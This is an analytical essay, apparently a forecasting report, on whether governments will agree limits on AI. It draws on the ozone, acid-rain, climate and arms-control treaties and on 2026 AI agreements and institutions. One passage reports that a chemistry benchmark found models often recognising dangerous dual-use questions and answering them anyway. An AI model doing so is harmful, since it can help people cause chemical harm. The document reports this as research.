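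Company restraint is therefore a different signal from state restraint. Anthropic and Moonshot limited what they sold or what they trained on, but neither can commit its government to anything. Their motives may include reputation and fear of lawsuits, which are not evidence of national policy. Companies can still make a norm look workable. Bidgood and Revill note that 54 space companies in 17 countries endorsed the commitment against anti-satellite tests, but this has not yet persuaded Moscow or Beijing. The three AI cases show that leading companies in the United States and China regard hacking ability as something to limit, but not that either government is preparing to limit its own use of it.

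### Governments and their own AI

No government has publicly capped its own frontier AI development or given up a class of military AI it wanted. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would let the US government block dangerous models, but none is law. The European Union's AI Act exempts military uses. American chip export controls restrict China, so they are not self-restraint. The Pentagon plans to have an Autonomous Warfare Command operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (DefenseScoop, 2026).

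The closest precedent for AI concerns nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France each committed to keeping humans in control of decisions to use them, and about two years later Biden and Xi agreed on the same principle. These commitments resemble Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons because the governments gave up an option none of them seems to have wanted, and a rival could do the same while giving up very little. As with the Biological Weapons Convention when it began, there is no outside means of checking compliance.

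If the historical pattern holds, the next matched limit on AI will cover another use that neither military values much, and it will come sooner if someone has already drafted the text. Hacking is a poor candidate because both governments use it for espionage. A limit on letting AI systems interfere with the other side's nuclear command networks looks more promising. Either government could announce this limit alone, and the other would have its own reasons to want it kept.

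## Framework conventions and partial agreements

Governments that cannot agree on limits sometimes sign a treaty to study the problem, exchange data and keep meeting, and leave the limits for later. A forecaster has to decide whether such a treaty is a step towards binding limits or a substitute for them. By December 2026 governments had one treaty of this kind on AI, along with a decision to draft rules on autonomous weapons, a declaration signed in Paris and a call from the UN Secretary-General for a global framework.

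### The parts of a framework convention

The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, signed on 22 March 1985, has most of the usual parts of a framework convention. Its parties accept a general duty to take "appropriate measures" against human activities likely to damage the ozone layer. They must cooperate in research and monitoring, and report what they do to a conference of all the parties. A permanent secretariat serves the conference, which can adopt protocols. Only states that have joined the convention may join a protocol. If the parties cannot agree on an amendment by consensus, three quarters of those voting can adopt it, or two thirds if it amends a protocol. The amendment then binds only the states that ratify it.

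A framework convention settles voting rules, dispute procedures and the secretariat's location, so negotiators of later protocols don't have to argue about them again. Because joining commits states to little, reluctant ones also take part, and their officials hear the evidence along with everyone else. But those states can then slow the talks from inside, and a government that signs can tell its voters it has acted.

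### What the Vienna Convention left out

The working group that drafted the convention had also tried to write a protocol on CFCs. The Toronto Group (Canada, Finland, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States), which first met in Toronto in 1984, wanted to extend its existing ban on aerosol uses to all countries. The European Community wanted to extend its existing cap on production capacity instead.

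Neither a cap on production capacity nor an aerosol ban would have stopped CFC use from growing, because European factories had spare capacity and the ban would not have covered other uses. A limit on total CFC use would have closed both gaps, but it would have required new cuts from both sides of the negotiation.

Talks on a protocol deadlocked in early 1985, and the convention that governments signed in Vienna contains no controls. It mentions CFCs only in an annex, in a list of substances for scientists to study. Twenty states and the European Community signed it on the first day, but Japan, a large CFC producer, did not.

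The conference also passed a separate resolution on CFCs, which proved more important than most of the treaty. The resolution asked UNEP to sponsor a workshop on the economics of controls, reconvene the negotiators, and call a diplomatic conference to adopt a protocol, "if possible in 1987". An observer in March 1985 could therefore have learned from public documents that the main producers except Japan had signed the treaty, that they had accepted a mandate to negotiate limits, and that the mandate had a target date.

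### From the ozone hole to Montreal

Eight weeks later, on 16 May 1985, *Nature* published a paper by Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey. The Survey's instruments at Halley Bay had measured ozone overhead since the International Geophysical Year of 1957. The October readings had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. The models of the time had not predicted a loss on that scale and could not explain it.

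UNEP's economic workshop met in Rome in May 1986 and in Leesburg, Virginia, that September. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, credits the informal discussions at Leesburg with getting delegations to move from their old positions. That autumn the United States proposed a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95 percent, far beyond its earlier aerosol ban. When formal talks resumed in December, the Community was still offering little more than its cap, but by April 1987 it was willing to accept a freeze and a 20 percent cut. That month, modellers from several countries met in Würzburg, ran the same emission scenarios and got broadly similar results, which made it harder to argue for delay.

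Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It covered five CFCs and three halons, which are fire-extinguishing chemicals that destroy ozone even more efficiently than CFCs. Consumption of the CFCs would freeze at the 1986 level in mid-1989, then fall to 80 percent of that level from mid-1993 and 50 percent from mid-1998. Halon consumption would freeze from 1992. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per head could delay the controls for ten years.

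Three features of the text settled disputes that had defeated the negotiators in 1985. The protocol limits consumption as well as production, and defines consumption by a formula:

$$\text{consumption} = \text{production} + \text{imports} - \text{exports}$$

The Americans had objected that if the treaty limited production alone, exporters could divide the permitted output among themselves and leave importing countries short. Limiting consumption as well prevented this. Negotiators also put the CFCs under a combined limit, weighting each by how much ozone it destroys, so a country could cut whichever uses were cheapest to give up, such as spray cans or solvents. The European Community could meet the consumption limits jointly.

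The Montreal Protocol's trade rules addressed the fear that production would move to countries that stayed out. Within a year of the protocol's entry into force, parties had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties. Restrictions on products containing them, such as refrigerators, would follow. The economist Scott Barrett argues that these rules did the most to secure full participation, because each country that joined made it more expensive for the others to remain outside.

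Parties can also adjust the protocol's cuts quickly. A two-thirds vote binds every party without a new ratification, provided that the majority accounts for at least half of the parties' consumption. Adding a chemical still needs an amendment. In London in 1990, the parties used these procedures to turn the 50 percent cut into a complete phase-out by 2000, and two years later they brought the date forward to 1996.

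### Whether the framework or the evidence did more

According to Benedick's *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991), the negotiators of the Montreal Protocol deliberately set the ozone hole aside, because scientists could not yet say whether CFCs had caused it, and argued instead about the slow global thinning that models predicted. Newspapers and textbooks often credit the hole for the protocol, but the dates support Benedick's account of the science. An aircraft expedition gathered the decisive measurements over Antarctica in August and September 1987, and its scientists announced their findings two weeks after the protocol was signed.

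Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives most weight to the international assessment completed in 1986 and to a few American officials who used it to press for deep cuts. The political scientist Karen Litfin gives more weight to the Antarctic ozone hole. In *Ozone Discourses* (1994), she argues that delegates kept the hole in mind even though it was off the agenda, and that it made precaution seem reasonable to people who would otherwise have asked for proof. Her claim is hard to test but plausible, because models predicted no more global ozone loss in 1987 than in 1979, when their predictions had persuaded almost nobody in Europe.

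Pressure also came from within the United States. An environmental group had sued the Environmental Protection Agency, and the settlement required the agency to decide on new CFC rules by late 1987. Members of Congress were proposing American cuts coupled with import restrictions. European producers therefore had to weigh a protocol against the possible loss of American sales. In the same period, DuPont decided to accept limits on CFCs.

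The convention and its resolution probably explain the Montreal Protocol's timing better than its content. The resolution had already given governments a forum, a working group and a target year, which they met. Without it, they would have needed a new mandate after the ozone hole was reported. Nothing in the Vienna documents suggested a 50 percent cut. If the evidence and the American position had stayed as they were in March 1985, the most likely result by 1987 would have been a weak protocol combining a production cap with a partial cut in aerosols.

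### Sulphur, 1979 to 1985

The Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution also made a general promise without a numerical limit. Scandinavian scientists had found that sulphur from British and central European power stations was acidifying their lakes. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wanted East-West cooperation on an uncontroversial subject, and the environment suited him. In November 1979 European governments, the United States and Canada signed the convention, agreeing to "endeavour to limit" air pollution and, as far as possible, gradually reduce it. West Germany and Britain had resisted anything firmer.

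The convention's most useful part was a monitoring network that measured pollutants across the continent and calculated how much sulphur each country sent to its neighbours. West Germany dropped its opposition to sulphur cuts in 1982, after foresters reported widespread damage to German trees. In March 1984 ten governments, including West Germany's, met in Ottawa and pledged to cut their sulphur emissions by 30 percent by 1993, without waiting for a treaty. Others joined them at a conference in Munich that June. The protocol signed at Helsinki in July 1985 made the pledge legally binding, with 1980 as the base year. Britain, Poland and the United States refused to sign.

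The convention came five years and eight months before the protocol, while the Ottawa pledge came only sixteen months before it. A forecaster who knew about the pledge could have predicted the protocol's numerical target, its deadline and most of its signatories.

All the parties met the target, and together they cut emissions by more than half, but it is much less clear that the protocol caused this. The political scientists Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova compared countries that ratified with those that did not, and found that the protocol had no discernible effect once they allowed for the keenest governments being the ones that joined. France was building nuclear power stations, and others were switching from coal to gas. Because most of the states had promised what they already meant to do, their prior pledges were excellent predictors of a signature, but the resulting treaty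 is weak evidence of cooperation.

### Climate, 1992 to 1997

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, opened for signature at Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, copied the Vienna design. Industrialised countries accepted only an "aim" of returning their emissions to 1990 levels. Thompson, in *Rational Design in Motion*, treats flexibility as the most important feature of the climate regime and asks how much of it resulted from uncertainty. Governments that did not know what cuts would cost had good reason to want room to adjust.

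The climate convention entered into force in March 1994, and in April 1995 its parties met in Berlin and adopted a mandate very similar to the Vienna resolution. It called on them to negotiate binding limits for industrialised countries by 1997, with no new commitments for developing ones. The Kyoto Protocol followed in December 1997, 32 months after the mandate, compared with 30 months between the Vienna resolution and Montreal. The dated mandate was an accurate predictor of signature in both cases.

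The Berlin mandate led to the Kyoto Protocol but did not show how well the protocol would work. The protocol required industrialised countries to cut emissions by an average of about 5 percent from 1990 levels by 2008–12. The United States signed but never ratified, Canada withdrew, and global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by nearly half between 1990 and 2010. Some of this was foreseeable. Five months before Kyoto, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that bound the United States without binding developing countries in the same period, and the Berlin mandate had already ruled out new commitments for developing countries.

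The climate problem was harder than the ozone problem partly because whole economies ran on fossil fuels, whereas CFCs were a few products made in a few dozen factories. It was also harder because the Kyoto Protocol, unlike the ozone agreement, had no trade rules against countries that stayed out. A framework convention can also produce no protocol. The parties to the 1994 UN convention on desertification have not adopted one in more than thirty years.

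### The belief that shallow agreements deepen

Many lawyers and diplomats recommend starting with a broad, undemanding treaty. They expect officials from member governments to meet regularly, learn the science and come to trust one another, so that within some years the governments accept duties they would have refused at the start. George Downs, Kyle Danish and Peter Barsoom called this the transformational model and tested it in "The Transformational Model of International Regime Design: Triumph of Hope or Experience?" (2000).

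One study tested the model in which agreements start with many members, decisions by consensus and weak duties, then demand more of their members over time. It compared multilateral environmental agreements that started this way with others that did not, and found little support for the model. Agreements that began broad and shallow did not deepen more than the others, and if anything they deepened less.

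The main objection to the test is that governments tend to use broad, shallow treaties for costly and divisive problems, so these treaties might deepen slowly because of the problem rather than the design. The test cannot fully rule this out, but it does undermine the usual argument for the model, which relies on the Montreal Protocol, because one success chosen for its fame is weak evidence about other treaties built the same way.

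Downs and Barsoom, with David Rocke, had proposed an alternative in 1998. They argued that a few committed states should begin with strict rules and admit others later. To see why the order matters, suppose five states prefer cuts of 0, 10, 20, 40 and 50 percent. If all five must agree, the cut is 0. If a majority decides, the cut is 20 percent, the middle state's preference. If the three states that want the deepest cuts begin alone and decide by majority, the cut is 40 percent. The other two can then join only on those terms, which they will do if staying outside harms them enough. Once inside, they might vote with the 20 percent state to weaken the rule, but three votes out of five are too few if changes need two thirds.

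The Montreal Protocol was closer to a partial agreement than its reputation suggests. The Vienna Convention was open to everyone, but only 24 states and the European Community signed the protocol on the day it was adopted. They included most of the large producers, and the protocol had trade rules to draw in other states and allowed a two-thirds vote to adjust the cuts. The sulphur protocol also went ahead without the reluctant states. In both cases the framework let a willing group act without everyone else's permission, which a consensus forum does not allow.

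### What an AI framework would have to contain

Several researchers have proposed a framework convention for AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews these proposals and stricter ones, most of which would place developers under oversight above a threshold of training compute. The proposed thresholds run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Any threshold would also go out of date as developers learned to train equally capable models with less compute. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, cited in the review, suggest revising a threshold as often as every couple of months.

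A treaty that needs ratification for each change could not keep up with that. A procedure like the Montreal Protocol's, in which a qualified majority adjusts the numbers for everyone, would come much closer, but meetings every year or every four years would still be too slow. Governments would have to let a technical body change the figure between meetings, and neither Washington nor Beijing has shown any sign of accepting that. Scholefield and her co-authors go further and propose letting an international network of AI safety institutes pause a developer's work.

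### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the European Union, adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. Parties must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, and must meet and report on what they have done. According to the preamble, further instruments may supplement the convention. It does not cover national defence, and parties may exempt activities that protect their national security.

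The Dutch government's treaty record, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists 21 signatories as of October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and the EU, but not China. Only the EU had ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, the convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so at least three of the remaining four must come from members such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine or the United Kingdom. The convention takes effect about three months after the requirement is met. If the remaining four ratifications came this month, it would enter into force in April 2027.

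The Vienna Convention took three and a half years to enter into force, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol before it did, so a slow start is not in itself a bad sign. But the AI convention lacks a counterpart to the Vienna resolution, since nobody has a mandate to negotiate a protocol on a specific subject, let alone by a given year.

Like those in Vienna, the negotiators also left a major question unsettled. Parties may choose whether to apply the convention's principles to private companies directly or to deal with companies through "other appropriate measures". In three declarations reproduced on Overheid.nl, Norway says it will apply the principles to companies, Ukraine says it prefers other measures, and the EU says it will rely on its own AI Act. The EU, like the delegations of 1985, has accepted an international rule that matches what it already does.

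### Declarations in Paris and Bridgetown

On 9 November 2026 President Macron of France launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its first signatories were six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (in Turkish). The text, reproduced in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), starts from the premise that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone.

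*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the AI companies that signed the call promised to build mechanisms for shutting down their systems, to have outside testing "where appropriate", and to share alerts about serious incidents. The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it is too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta were not among the first to sign.

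Two weeks later, Macron claimed that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, and argued that access to markets should depend on accepting the principles. This is the Paris Call's most interesting link with the Montreal Protocol, whose trade rules made it expensive to stay out. However, a customs officer in 1990 could check whether a drum contained CFC-12 and whether it came from a party to the protocol, while no official can check compliance with a phrase like "where appropriate". Market access could be a strong incentive once it is tied to a specific rule, and the EU market is large enough to matter to companies.

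On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments for a common framework for managing AI risk. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models. Accounts of the timetable differ. In allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), which carries the UN's own news report, he calls on governments only to "begin discussions". Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) and an AFP report in The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), both report that he urged them to develop the framework within a year.

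Even the stricter version is a request, since Guterres cannot open negotiations. He leaves office at the end of December, so a successor would have to take up the idea. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he repeated it to the Security Council the next day and called for common baselines for frontier systems and binding talks on autonomous weapons. The nearest counterpart in the ozone history is the suggestion of April 1980, which came from governments and led to a working group. The General Assembly committee's split vote on AI governance two days after the Bridgetown summit makes a similar response less likely.

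### The decision on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in Geneva in October 1980, is a framework convention, with general provisions in the main text and rules on particular weapons in separate protocols. A 1995 protocol banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely. For 13 years, the convention's members have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

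In October 2026 Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the relevant committee at the November review conference, proposed a mandate to negotiate. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the proposal set a 2028 deadline for a draft protocol, with 15 days of negotiation in each of the two years before it. Seven countries had wanted 25 days and a draft in 2027. A related UN resolution won 163 votes in the same month.

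The conference opened on 16 November, and at first a clear majority backed a mandate for a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026), a critical account by a writer close to the campaign for a treaty, describes the text weakening almost by the hour. Opponents proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". The protocol became a "framework protocol", though few delegates knew what that would mean under a treaty that was already a framework. It then became an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and later simply an instrument. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both, and they were removed by 3:30 a.m.

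The governments finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Ziegler, an international lawyer at the University of Lausanne, notes in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) that the 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Løvold judges that the planned instrument has no clear content or settled legal status.

The decision is still a change from earlier mandates, which only asked experts to discuss possible elements of an instrument. But its wording reflects what the objectors would not accept, and those states can veto every later step.

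| Text | Mandate to write binding rules | Deadline | Position of the main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention and resolution, 1985 | Yes, for a protocol on CFCs | 1987, "if possible" | The United States, the European Community and the Soviet Union signed |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | None | None | The United States has signed but not ratified; China has not signed |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | None | None | Neither was among the first signatories |
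| Guterres's call, November 2026 | None; a request to governments | One year, in press accounts | China favours UN-centred rules; the United States opposes them |
| Autonomous weapons decision, November 2026 | To draft an instrument whose legal force is undecided | 2028 in the mandate first proposed | The United States, China and Russia are all parties, each with a veto |

No AI text has all three of the features that made the Vienna resolution a good predictor. The weapons decision comes closest, and is the only one with both a drafting task and the main powers taking part. Supporters of a treaty wanted a draft by 2028. Some document by the end of that year is quite possible, because the objectors would give up little by accepting a nonbinding text. A binding protocol by then that includes Russia and the United States looks improbable, perhaps one chance in ten.

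The majority can also negotiate outside the convention. After the convention produced a weak revised protocol on landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing states to negotiate a full ban elsewhere. More than 120 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty in December 1997, fourteen months after the invitation, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Løvold expects supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons to leave the Geneva forum too. If they do, a forecast that states will sign a binding treaty may prove right even though the treaty does not yet bind the countries with the most advanced military AI.

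## Agencies, negotiators and standing forums

When governments agreed in November 2026 to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons, they could give the work to a Geneva forum that already had a secretariat, a calendar and delegates who knew the subject. Most other proposed limits on AI have no comparable forum. Negotiating capacity consists of staff with technical knowledge, a settled way to resolve disputes inside a government, draft texts ready to table, and a forum that rivals already attend. Governments often build this capacity before they know whether they will use it. It is easy to track because it leaves a public trail of laws, budgets and meeting records, but it is not necessarily a good predictor of a treaty.

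### The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency

William Foster, a former Marshall Plan administrator, led the American experts at the 1958 conference on surprise attack and concluded that his government had prepared badly. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *25 years in arms control's bureaucratic trenches* (1986), Kennedy charged that the Eisenhower administration had fewer than 100 people studying disarmament. After his inauguration, Kennedy brought in John McCloy, a Republican who had been High Commissioner in occupied Germany. McCloy's two tasks, according to ADST's *Stopping the madness through arms control and disarmament* (2016), were to restart talks with the Soviets and set up a permanent agency. Kennedy signed the law creating the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency on 26 September 1961, and Foster became its first director.

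*Public Law 87-297* (1961) gave the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency "primary responsibility within the Government" for arms control, under the direction of the Secretary of State. It required the agency to develop theoretical and practical knowledge of disarmament, and created an advisory committee that had to meet at least twice a year. The law also barred the government from committing the United States to disarm or to limit its forces or weapons except by treaty or new legislation. This reassured members of Congress who feared disarmament by stealth, but it did not stop a president from making cuts on his own, as Nixon did with biological weapons.

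With a staff of a few hundred at most, the agency had to win over much larger departments. The Heritage Foundation's *The State Department and Arms Control* counted at least ten departments and agencies working on arms control. Goodby, who worked at the agency during the test ban talks, argues that a small body could still play a unique role because its mandate cut across departments and it had direct access to the president. His own experience somewhat undercuts this, since he had to send his ideas to Kennedy through the British embassy and Macmillan.

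Treaty-making did not closely track the agency's budget and influence. Krepon's *ACDA* describes how the White House reduced both after Nixon's re-election and appointed a sceptic, Fred Iklé, to run the agency. Reagan, another sceptic, also clashed with the agency in his first term, yet he signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles in 1987. The Heritage Foundation's 1990s paper *Abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* credits Reagan's military build-up for that treaty, and argues that too little remained to negotiate to justify spending $61.2 million a year on the agency. The State Department absorbed the agency in 1999. American and Russian negotiators still completed the New START treaty on nuclear weapons in about a year, in 2009 and 2010, though they could draw on an earlier treaty's text and many experienced officials.

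### Settling the American position for SALT

Before a government can negotiate with a rival, its departments have to agree on what to ask for. Johnson's officials had agreed on an opening position for strategic arms talks by August 1968, when the invasion of Czechoslovakia stopped the talks from going ahead. Nixon ordered a new study instead of using that position, so some of the capacity Johnson's officials had built up was of little use to him. The talks began only in November 1969.

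Kissinger then created and chaired the Verification Panel, which included senior officials from the State and Defense Departments, the Joint Chiefs, the CIA and the arms control agency. The panel studied each possible limit separately, rather than asking each department for its ideal treaty. For each limit, it asked what American intelligence could detect, how soon it would notice cheating, and what the United States could do about it. The panel then combined the limits into complete packages for Nixon to choose from. A department that disliked a package had to dispute a particular estimate, which was harder than opposing the talks.

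The United States offered two such packages in Vienna in April 1970, and the Soviet Union rejected both. Private talks between Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, ended the deadlock in May 1971. Gerard Smith, who headed both the arms control agency and the American delegation, learned of the deal only shortly before its announcement. An outsider could have identified Smith as the official negotiator without knowing that Kissinger was negotiating the deal. The panel's work was still useful because it let Kissinger bargain quickly over missile limits that his government had already analysed. However, Smith later criticised the results of leaving the experts out.

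### The Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee

An earlier Geneva committee, with five members from each Cold War alliance, collapsed in June 1960 when the Soviet bloc walked out. Its replacement, the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, opened more than twenty months later, in March 1962, which is a rough guide to how long rivals can take to rebuild a forum.

The new committee added eight non-aligned countries, including India, Sweden and Brazil. France never took its seat. The American and Soviet delegates were permanent co-chairs, so they had routine reasons to meet even when relations were poor. The United States submitted its hotline paper there in December 1962 and later worked there on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

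The history of that treaty shows fairly clearly how capacity and political will interact. The United States tabled a draft in August 1965, and the Soviet Union produced its own a month later. The two texts differed over NATO's plans for a shared nuclear force that would include West Germany, and the committee could not resolve the difference. Cameron finds that the two governments compromised in the second half of 1966, after continued Chinese nuclear tests and further evidence that India was moving towards a weapon. The United States let the plan for a shared force lapse, and the Soviet Union stopped asking for an explicit ban on NATO's existing arrangements.

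In August 1967 the co-chairs submitted identical drafts, with the article on inspections left blank, and states signed the treaty the following July. The two governments, not the forum, produced the compromise, but because the forum already existed, they did not then need to find a venue, agree who should attend or draft a text from scratch.

### Mostafa Tolba and the UN Environment Programme

Mostafa Tolba, an Egyptian microbiologist, ran UNEP from the mid-1970s until 1992 on roughly $30 million a year in voluntary contributions. During the ozone talks of April 1987, he brought the heads of the main delegations into small private sessions, where they worked from his own text and could discuss concessions without making them in public.

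UNEP also allows a rare comparison, because it worked on several problems at once with the same leader and many of the same lawyers. In 1981 government legal experts meeting in Montevideo chose the ozone layer, hazardous waste and marine pollution from land as its three priorities. The ozone work led to the Vienna Convention. Governments asked UNEP for a hazardous waste treaty in June 1987 and adopted the Basel Convention 21 months later, starting from guidelines that experts had already drafted. They accepted only non-binding measures on marine pollution from land, with guidelines in 1985 and a programme in 1995.

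What governments wanted probably explains the difference. Ozone loss threatened everyone, and African governments were angry about foreign companies dumping toxic waste on their territory. Pollution from land came from farms, sewers and cities, and most governments considered it a domestic or regional matter. Three cases are few, but they suggest that capacity speeds up agreements governments already want. Governments can also take work away from a capable body. In December 1990 the UN General Assembly set up its own committee to negotiate the climate convention instead of leaving it to UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization.

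### The Conference on Disarmament and the fissile material ban

The Eighteen-Nation Committee grew into today's Conference on Disarmament, which has 65 members and meets in Geneva for 24 weeks a year. It has a UN secretariat, and many members keep an ambassador there. It produced the Chemical Weapons Convention and then, in two and a half years, the text of a treaty banning all nuclear tests. India blocked that text in August 1996, so Australia took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it the next month. The conference has not produced a treaty since.

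Its best-known unfinished task is a ban on producing fissile material (plutonium and highly enriched uranium) for weapons. In March 1995 the members agreed on a mandate to negotiate one, drafted by the Canadian ambassador Gerald Shannon. They formed a negotiating committee in August 1998, but it met for only a few weeks and they did not renew it. For most of the next decade governments argued over whether to link the ban to other subjects, such as weapons in space. In May 2009 they adopted a programme of work that included the ban, but Pakistan then stopped them from carrying it out.

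Pakistan objects that a ban on new production would leave India with its larger stock of material and prevent Pakistan from catching up. The Shannon mandate did not settle whether a treaty would cover existing stocks, so Pakistan had no assurance that the talks would address its main concern. Because the conference decides by consensus, one government could prevent negotiations from starting.

An observer in 1995 might have expected a treaty, because the conference was a permanent forum with an experienced staff, a written mandate and a recent record of success. More than 31 years later, it has not produced one. The mandate lacked a deadline, unlike the Vienna resolution on CFCs, but a deadline would hardly have changed Pakistan's calculation.

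Bilateral forums can fail more quietly. New START created a commission of American and Russian officials to handle disputes. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that in January 2023 the United States complained that Russia had not attended a commission meeting since October 2021. A month later Russia suspended its participation in the treaty.

### Which measures carry information

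Budgets, staff numbers, named negotiators, mandates and tabled texts can all be tracked through public sources. Budgets and staff numbers are of little use for predicting when a treaty will come. The American agency lost money and influence between major treaties, and kept its budget in years that produced none. A named negotiator is a more useful signal if he has clear authority to settle, as Harriman did in Moscow in 1963, but Smith's case shows that a negotiator can hold the title without that authority.

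Joint or identical drafts from the Soviet Union and the United States have the best record as a signal. When the two countries tabled such drafts in Geneva, a treaty usually followed. They tabled them on the spread of nuclear weapons in 1967, weapons on the seabed in 1969, biological weapons in 1971 and hostile changes to the natural environment in 1975. The treaties opened for signature 10, 16, 8 and 21 months later, respectively. A draft from only one side is a much weaker signal. The United States tabled a full draft of a chemical weapons ban in April 1984, and states signed the treaty almost nine years later.

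Matching texts do not always lead to a treaty. In July 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union presented a joint proposal to ban radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Some other countries wanted the treaty to cover attacks on nuclear power plants too, relations between the superpowers collapsed after the invasion of Afghanistan, and no treaty followed. Matching texts preceded a treaty in four of the five cases, but they appear late, after the two most powerful governments have settled their main differences.

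| Measure | Historical example | AI in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | The US arms control agency received $61.2 million a year in the 1990s | The US testing centre receives $10 million a year |
| Staff and leadership | Sceptics ran the agency at times, and treaties still followed | The US centre has an acting director |
| Named negotiator | Harriman in July 1963, with authority to settle | Bessent leads the talks with China, which cover much else |
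| Mandate | A target date for CFC limits (1985); none for fissile material (1995) | The United States and China have agreed to exchange views |
| Matching texts | Four treaties out of five | No draft limits from either government |

### AI testing institutes and their network

The American government's main technical body for AI is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which began as the AI Safety Institute and has since changed its name twice. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it receives $10 million a year, about one eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*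 (Bennet, 2026) reports that the head of NIST took over as acting director.

The centre has also stopped publishing its assessments of AI models, and by August members of Congress were asking why. Former officials said the administration had asked the centre's leaders to report informally to the White House. Critics fear this will let politics or industry influence the findings, while others think it could bring the centre more prominence and money. Judging by Goodby's account of the arms control agency, access to the president would help the centre prepare a negotiating position. But foreign governments may be less willing to believe secret test results produced under White House supervision.

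The centre also relies on outside companies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions that tests how much AI models help people with chemistry that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, developed it under an agreement announced in February 2025 and published the results in October 2026. Scale found that models often recognised a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway. The benchmark covers a single subject and took twenty months, which is slow when the models it tests change every few months.

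Scale's policy chief stressed that the questions must be kept secret, because models that have seen a test can score well without having the skill it measures. This makes Bessent's plan to compare testing methods with China harder. Giving Beijing the questions would spoil the test and might also reveal what Washington worries about most. The two sides could more easily exchange procedures, such as how to measure the help a model gives a novice.

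Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of roughly $80 million, according to a comparison by ABC, and had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. In February 2025, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing universities, laboratories and state think tanks rather than a single new agency. The association represents China in foreign exchanges more than it tests models.

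Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, founded an international network of such institutes in November 2024. The network has run joint tests, and in December 2025 it dropped the word "safety" from its name. It can help its members agree on methods, but because China does not belong, it cannot give Washington and Beijing a standing forum like the one Washington and Moscow had in the Eighteen-Nation Committee.

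### Regulators proposed in Congress

A government that promises another government it will limit its own AI companies needs the legal power to make them comply. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three frontier AI bills before Congress, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organisations to test models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies. It would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or the inputs used to develop them. Of the three, only the SAFE AI Act clearly provides a way to enforce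 such a limit if the United States and China ever agreed on one.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so if the president signed it in June 2027, they would begin in December 2028. That would be late for any deal reached in the next two years, although the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models.

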